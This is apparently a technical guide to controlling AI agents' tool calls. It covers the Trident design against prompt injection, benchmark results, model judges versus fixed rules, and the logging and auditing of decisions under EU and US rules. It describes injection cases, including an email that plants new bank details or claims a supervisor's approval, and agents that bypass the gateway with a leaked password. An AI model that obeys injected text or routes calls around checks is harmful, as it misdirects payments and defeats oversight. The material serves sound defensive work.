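Some requests need permissions that nobody can list in advance. *Trident*, from November 2026, gives the example of an employee whose manager has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event. The employee asks the agent to "take care of what it asks for" and pay from the team account. The agent needs the email to work out the right payment, but an attacker may have added a line with new bank details that would lead it to make the wrong one.

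Two designs from 2025, Conseca and Progent, had a model write a policy for each task. Conseca gives the model only trusted context, such as the user's request. Progent also has the model update the policy as tool results arrive. This makes Progent more flexible, but an attacker's text in those results can cause the model to widen the policy.

*Trident* (2026) keeps Conseca's restriction and splits the rest of the agent in two. One model plans the work but never reads untrusted text. Another reads the text but can't call tools. The policy-writing model gets only the user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool descriptions, and it finishes before anyone opens the email. An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks all their outputs. It enforces several layers of policy:

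| Layer | Who writes it | In the caterer example |
|---|---|---|
| Root policy | Administrator, before deployment | Pay at most $5,000, and only to one of three vendors on file |
| Task ceiling | Model, from the user's request | One payment, plus replies to Jane and one vendor contact |
| Initial task policy | Model, from the user's request | Read the email and reply to Jane, but make no payment yet |
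| Template | Administrator writes it, model selects it | One payment to an account, if the account comes from a vendor record |

Before the task starts, a solver checks that each layer fits inside the one above:

```
calls in the initial policy  ⊆  calls in the ceiling  ⊆  calls in the root policy
```

It makes the same comparison for sequences of calls and checks that every account the template could accept falls within the ceiling. If the model writes a careless policy, that policy can be as broad as the root policy but no broader.

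The template lets the policy adapt without another decision by a model. When the agent looks up the caterer in the vendor records, the monitor copies the account from that record into the template, which then allows one payment to that account. The attacker's account comes from the email, so the template doesn't allow a payment to it. No trusted record contains the amount, so that also comes from the email, and the attacker could inflate the bill up to $5,000.

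If a call passes the root policy but not the task's own policies, the monitor asks the user to approve it. Approval covers only that exact call, once. A call that breaks the root policy fails without the user being asked, so a tired user can't approve it.

The planner still has to learn something about the email, so it can ask questions with a fixed set of answers, and the monitor measures each answer in bits. The answer to "Does this contain an invoice?" counts as one bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If the budgets total B bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^B different runs. This limit is proven but loose. The median run in the main benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for such answers, and even 19 bits allow more than half a million runs. The budgets were too high to stop anything in the main tests, so the results below come from hiding the text,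 enforcing the policies and asking the user.

The team built a benchmark of 45 tasks, ReplanInject, in which the content that carries the attack usually also determines the plan. The table assumes a careful user who rejects any request that shows the attacker's call:

| Defense | Tasks completed under attack, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
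|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 11.9% | 55.7% | 5.8% |
| FIDES with user approvals | 36.6% | 0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads the email, so it is safe but rarely finishes these tasks. FIDES outperforms Trident with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its planner often reads text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user's review can stop an attack. When the user approved everything, attacks succeeded in 3.4% to 4.8% of Trident's runs across four models, 6.0% to 6.5% of FIDES's across two, and 7.0% to 41.8% of Progent's across four.

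The team used older models because the newest ones resist the attacks in such benchmarks. Adding Trident to a current model would probably prevent fewer attacks than these figures suggest.

The assumption that users review approval requests carefully is also generous. Trident asked for about one approval per attacked run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's call. Users who see mostly legitimate requests are prone to approval fatigue.

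Trident did worst on tasks where the actions to take depended on the content, such as "Sort out this morning's complaints", completing 22.0% to 41.4% of them under attack. A run on ReplanInject also cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent, and took an average of 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 or 96 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That expense is easier to justify for a $5,000 payment than for a question about opening hours.

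### The case for and against model judges

Supporters of model judges point out that an agent may have permission to do something its task doesn't require. Google Cloud, for example, wants to stop an agent from opening a customer's credit report when the task doesn't call for it, even if the agent has permission. Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* argues more broadly that agents must understand and follow the norms of each context. It draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same information can be proper to share in one setting and improper in another. A patient's diagnosis, for instance, may go to a specialist but not to an employer. No list of fields covers all such norms, but a model can read the surrounding conversation.

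Critics reply that the judge is as open to prompt injection as the agent. AWS tells designers to treat an agent's model as an untrusted actor, and the same reasoning applies to a judge that reads an attacker's email, which might claim that a supervisor has approved the refund. Databricks, a data-platform company that offers both fixed rules and model judges, describes a partial defense in *Custom guardrail examples*. It wraps the text under review and instructs the judge to treat it as untrusted data. That should help, but it still depends on the judge following an instruction in its prompt.

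Fixed rules contain mistakes too. One of AWS's sample policies is supposed to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but its code is `context.input.amount < 500`, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Because the rule makes this mistake every time, a single test with a $500 refund would reveal it, whereas a language model judge that is right in three tests can still be wrong in the fourth.

Much of the dispute goes away if the judge can only refuse calls, because an attacker who fools it can still do only what the fixed rules allow. A company creates a risk when it loosens a fixed rule because it has a judge. If the retailer raised its limit to $1,000 for refunds with "a convincing reason", an attacker could get the larger refund by making one up.

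### How often judges are wrong, and what they cost

Google's documentation gives no error rates for its judge. The closest figures from live use are those given earlier for Anthropic's model that reviews coding agents' actions. If Google's judge had the same error rates, it would wrongly block one or two of the retailer's 400 legitimate refunds a day and miss about one in six bad ones. That miss rate is acceptable only if the judge is backed up by other checks.

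In most other studies, the judge reviews a complete record of an agent's work. This is easier in one way, because the record shows how the job ended, but the results still vary a lot. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) compared judges on four security benchmarks using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe runs a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The two best judges averaged 77.8 and 74.1, and the others scored between 49.4 and 61.0. On one of the easier benchmarks, the leading judge still missed about 15% of the unsafe runs.

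A cheaper judge model can be too inaccurate to use. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model that checked each step raised no false alarms on clean runs, while an 8-billion-parameter model used the same way flagged every clean run as faulty. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared model judging with human review on transaction agents in live use and found that the judge missed most of the defects.

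A judge also processes a lot of text for each decision. In Google's sample log, the verdict on one refund used 1,859 tokens, nearly all of them input. *MCAIR* (2026) measured judge calls at about one to three seconds each, though it ran them after the agent had finished. At those rates, a job with ten tool calls would need roughly 18,600 extra tokens and take 10 to 30 seconds longer. It therefore makes sense to use fixed checks for the clear cases and call the judge only for the rest, as Agent-Sentry does.

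### Dividing the refund agent's rules

The retailer could divide its rules like this:

| Rule | Mechanism | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund less than $200, on orders up to 90 days old | Cedar | No model takes part |
| Give at most $200 in total value per order without a supervisor | Running total in the payment database, checked by Cedar | No model takes part |
| Never send a customer a threat | Cedar `forbid` with a classifier score | A threat goes out, or a harmless email doesn't |
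| Within the limit, refund only a "reasonable" amount | Model judge that can refuse or send the case to a person | The retailer loses up to $200, or a customer waits |
| Do only what this customer's complaint requires | Policy written for the task, inside fixed limits | The agent has more or less freedom than it needs, within those limits |
| Refund only if the blender really broke | Warehouse record or a person | No model takes part |

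The judge's rule about reasonable refunds will need to be more detailed than the handbook's. Databricks recommends listing what to flag and what to leave alone, and explaining how to settle borderline cases. The refunds manager might tell the judge to flag a full refund for a scratched box, but not for a machine that won't turn on.

In a dry run, the manager may also find that the judge keeps applying a simple rule. If nearly every refund it flags is for more than the customer paid, the retailer can add the purchase price to the request and write that limit in Cedar. The judge then has fewer decisions to make, and the retailer has one more rule it can test.

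## How are decisions recorded and audited?

Suppose a customer disputes a refused refund three months later. By then the order is older, the employee may have changed jobs and the policy may have a new limit, so the retailer can explain the refusal only if it kept a record at the time. For a $150 refund on a 120-day-old order, the record could look like this:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-58213",
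  "time": "2026-12-04T10:42:07Z",
  "agent": "refund-agent-02",
  "user": "employee-118",
  "tool": "process_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "11871", "amount_cents": 15000},
  "facts": {
    "role": {"value": "refund-agent", "source": "login token"},
    "order_age_days": {"value": 120, "source": "order database"}
  },
  "policy_version": "refunds-2026-11-30",
  "mode": "enforce",
  "decision": "deny",
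  "rules": ["refund-90-day-ban"],
  "reason": "Order is more than 90 days old",
  "tool_ran": false
}
```

The record names the agent and the employee it was working for. The `facts` field keeps the values the engine used and where they came from, so an auditor can tell a database value from one the model wrote. The policy version points to the exact file in version control. If the engine had allowed the refund, the payment system would have added a second entry under the same decision ID with the amount it paid, because an approved refund can still fail.

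### What OPA, AWS and Google record

*Decision Logs* describes how Open Policy Agent (OPA) records decisions. Each entry contains the full input, the result, the time, a decision ID and the revision of the bundle (the package of policy files) that OPA had loaded. If the rules have IDs, the entry also lists the rules that succeeded. OPA records the agent and the user only if the enforcement point includes them in the input. OPA can't record whether the tool ran, so the enforcement point has to log that itself, using the decision ID that OPA returns.

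AWS records the policy decision separately from the tool's result. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) set a $1,000 limit, put the gateway in dry-run (`LOG_ONLY`) mode and requested a $2,000 refund. The application log contained the amount and the tool's message that the refund had succeeded, but nothing about the policy. The DENY decision was in the trace, a timed record of the steps a request goes through. An auditor with only the application log would miss the violation, while one who read the trace but overlooked its `LOG_ONLY` field would wrongly think the gateway had blocked the refund.

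Neither log in Kanno's example includes the user or the policy's version, but the example used the preview, and AWS may have added them since. According to AWS, the trace data exists only if the company has turned on tracing.

Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* lists log fields for the tool's name, the registered destination and the component that handled authorization, but none for the tool's arguments. Some access decisions and the content scanner's results go to separate logs. Google also advises tracing only 1% or 0.1% of requests in busy systems. At 1%, about four of the retailer's 400 daily refunds would be traced. The retailer can trace them all by having its application mark every refund for tracing and setting the gateway to honor the mark.

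| | OPA | AWS AgentCore, in Kanno's test | Google's Agent Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | In the input, unless masked | In the application log | Not among the listed fields |
| Decision | In the log entry | In the trace | In the gateway log |
| Explanation | IDs of successful rules, if they have IDs | A reason and the policies that decided | The component that handled authorization |
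| Policy version | Bundle revision | Policy engine's ID, no version | Not among the listed fields |

Google's semantic policy engine uses a model to judge each call and returns a written reason when it denies one. Google Cloud intends this to help the agent explain the refusal to the user. This reason is weaker evidence than a rule's ID because a model generated it, and even if it sounds plausible, it may not be why the call was denied.

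### Replaying old decisions

An auditor can rerun a recorded request through the policy version used at the time. With fixed rules, the result should be the same, as long as the auditor also restores the schema and outside state that Millstone and colleagues include in their definition of a deterministic check. A different result probably means that the record is missing a fact or that someone has altered it.

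The retailer can also replay old requests against a new policy. If the refunds manager wants to raise the limit from $200 to $300, a replay of last month's refusals lists the refunds the new limit would allow. The replay can't test a rule that needs a fact nobody recorded, such as the price the customer paid.

Some rules depend on values from outside the request. For example, a rule that allows refunds only in office hours reads the clock, so a replay at midnight would refuse every refund. OPA solves this by storing the results of these lookups in the log entry, but it omits them if they make the entry too large, which is most likely when a rule has fetched a long document. To replay Dogwood's rules about earlier actions, the auditor needs all the session's events in their original order. AWS's trace data includes the exact time the engine used to order each request.

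A model's verdict can't be replayed in the same way, even if the company has kept the conversation, the rules and the proposed call. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token and usually picks among the likely ones at random. Always taking the most likely token reduces the variation, but small rounding differences between computations can still change the result. The provider may also have replaced the model since. An auditor could run the model 20 times and find that it denies the call 17 times, which shows that the case was not clear-cut but doesn't reproduce the original decision.

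Replay works better when the model only supplies a score to a fixed rule, as in AWS's guardrail policies. If the retailer records the score, it can repeat the comparison with the threshold exactly, or find out which emails would have gone through if the threshold had been 0.3 instead of 0.2.

### Rules that never fire and permissions nobody uses

The retailer can count rule IDs over several months to find rules that have never affected a decision. The 90-day ban might be unused because no one asked for a late refund, or because a misspelled field name has disabled it. A test refund on an old order would show which explanation is correct.

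The same log can show which permissions an agent has but doesn't use. Google Cloud calls these dormant permissions and recommends giving agents only the privileges they need. If the agent may issue discounts but hasn't done so in six months, removing that permission disrupts little and limits what an attacker could do through the agent. The retailer should first check whether a yearly job, such as a stock clearance, needs the permission.

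These counts are accurate only if the log is complete. OPA lets a company discard selected entries to save space, and one example in its documentation drops every allowed request of a certain kind. If a retailer did this for refunds, the counts would wrongly show that nobody had used the refund permission.

### Finding calls that bypassed the check

The gateway's log can't contain a call that never reached the gateway. To find one, the retailer has to start from the payment system's own log and look for refunds with no matching permission:

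```sql
SELECT p.refund_id, p.order_id, p.amount_cents, p.account
FROM payment_refunds p
LEFT JOIN gateway_log g
  ON  g.decision_id  = p.decision_id
  AND g.decision     = 'allow'
  AND g.order_id     = p.order_id
  AND g.amount_cents = p.amount_cents
WHERE g.decision_id IS NULL;
```

This query returns each refund for which the gateway has no "allow" entry with the same ID, order and amount. It checks the order and amount as well as the ID because a program that bypassed the gateway could copy an ID from an approved refund. The payment system should also accept each ID only once.

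The query has to cover all refunds, not just those made under the agent's own account. The retailer most wants to find cases where an agent used a password that a developer left in a settings file, and the payment system would record those refunds under the developer's account. The results will also include legitimate refunds that employees made by hand, which the retailer then has to account for.

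The opposite mismatch is informative too:

| Gateway's log | Payment system's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refund paid | A bypass, a refund by an employee or a lost log entry |
| Deny | Refund paid | Dry-run mode, or an enforcement point that ignored the decision |
| Allow | Nothing | The payment failed, or the agent's call never arrived |
| Allow, $150 | Refund paid, $750 | Something changed the amount after the check |

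Cloud providers keep logs that can serve as the second log in the comparison. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes logs of who did what, where and when, but each project's log covers only resources directly in that project. A comparison limited to one project would miss an agent's access to a database in another. If an agent edits a file on its own machine, there may be no second log unless the company records operations there.

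### Altered and missing entries

Someone who steals money through an agent has a reason to edit the log afterwards. A common defense is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data gives a different code. Each entry includes the code of the one before:

```
hash of entry n = SHA-256(contents of entry n, hash of entry n-1)
```

If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, and an auditor can detect the change.

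A hash chain protects only the fields included in the hash. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit uses one, but the draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* warns that version 1.0 does not cover the policy version, the approver's identity or the hash of the arguments. Its list of covered fields also omits the policy decision and the matched rule. Someone could therefore replace the name of the supervisor who approved a refund, and the chain would still pass verification. In version 1.1, Microsoft plans to cover the three fields named in the warning.

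A hash chain can reveal changes to the log but can't prevent them, so Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, goes too far when it calls the log "tamper-proof". Anyone who controls the entire log can alter an entry without being detected by recomputing every hash after it. The retailer can guard against this by regularly copying the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't change.

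A log can also lose entries without anyone tampering with it. OPA drops entries that exceed a rate limit the company has set. Under Microsoft's specification, logging must not delay a decision, so the toolkit discards the oldest events when the export queue is full (1,024 events by default). A burst of harmless calls from an agent might push out the record of a harmful one. For refunds, it seems better to write the record first and refuse the call if the write fails, although a broken log would then stop all refunds.

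### Customers' data and employees' behavior

Decision logs can become a second copy of the data that the policies protect. The application log in Kanno's test kept the request and the tool's response as plain text. If the order lookup returned a customer's address, the log would contain it too, and engineers without access to the order database might be able to read it.

OPA can remove or replace chosen fields before it sends a log entry, and it lists the fields it changed. The retailer can safely remove a card number because no refund rule uses it, but if it removes the amount, nobody can replay the decision. Microsoft's specification has an optional field that holds only a hash of the arguments. An auditor can use the hash to check a copy of the arguments stored elsewhere, but can't recover the arguments from it.

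The logs also describe employees. Because each record names the user, a manager could see how many refunds each person requests, how many the engine refuses and when each person starts work. Microsoft's Purview goes further by storing employees' prompts and the AI's responses in their mailboxes, where investigators can search them. It also offers tools that look for harassment or risky use of AI. Microsoft says these tools replace names with pseudonyms and restrict access by role. Pseudonyms help in a large company, but if only one person works on Sundays, a timestamp is enough to identify them. The retailer could give managers totals for each team and open individual records only for a specific investigation.

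### What EU law and US standards require

The EU's AI Act has the most specific legal duties, which apply to high-risk systems such as AI for screening job applicants or assessing credit. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk. But if the retailer used AI to evaluate employees from the agent's logs, that system could well be, because the Act's high-risk list includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

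The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer (the organization that uses the system). The article prescribes specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't require a policy version or a rule ID.

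The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and to retain the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

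| High-risk systems | Logging and deployer duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

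The six-month minimum can conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company could keep full records for six months, then delete the names and customer details but keep the amounts, rules and decisions for testing new policies.

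SP 800-53, the general catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, calls for audit records that establish what happened, when and where, the source and outcome, and who or what was involved. The record at the start of this section would cover most of that. In August 2025, NIST announced plans to adapt the catalog to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents.

### What a log of permitted calls does not prove

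An "allow" entry in the log shows that the engine permitted a call, but not that the rule was correct. The entry looks the same if the rule's author typed $2,000 instead of the handbook's $200. Microsoft's toolkit, described earlier, allows every call if nobody has loaded any rules, so an auditor should be suspicious of a log with no refusals and try a refund that the policy ought to block.

A logged approval is also weak evidence that a person considered the case. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a privacy professionals' association, says much the same of an organizational chart offered as proof of human oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the conditions for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The retailer could also log when each request reached the supervisor. If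 most approvals took two seconds, the supervisor probably wasn't reading the requests.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a demanding reading of an article about tracing how the system functions, and regulators may not adopt it. But the earlier blender refund fits this description of failures, because one agent's message to another left out the condition about the return. The log would show an ordinary permitted refund, so an auditor would find the mistake only by comparing the refund with the employee's original request and the warehouse's record of returns.
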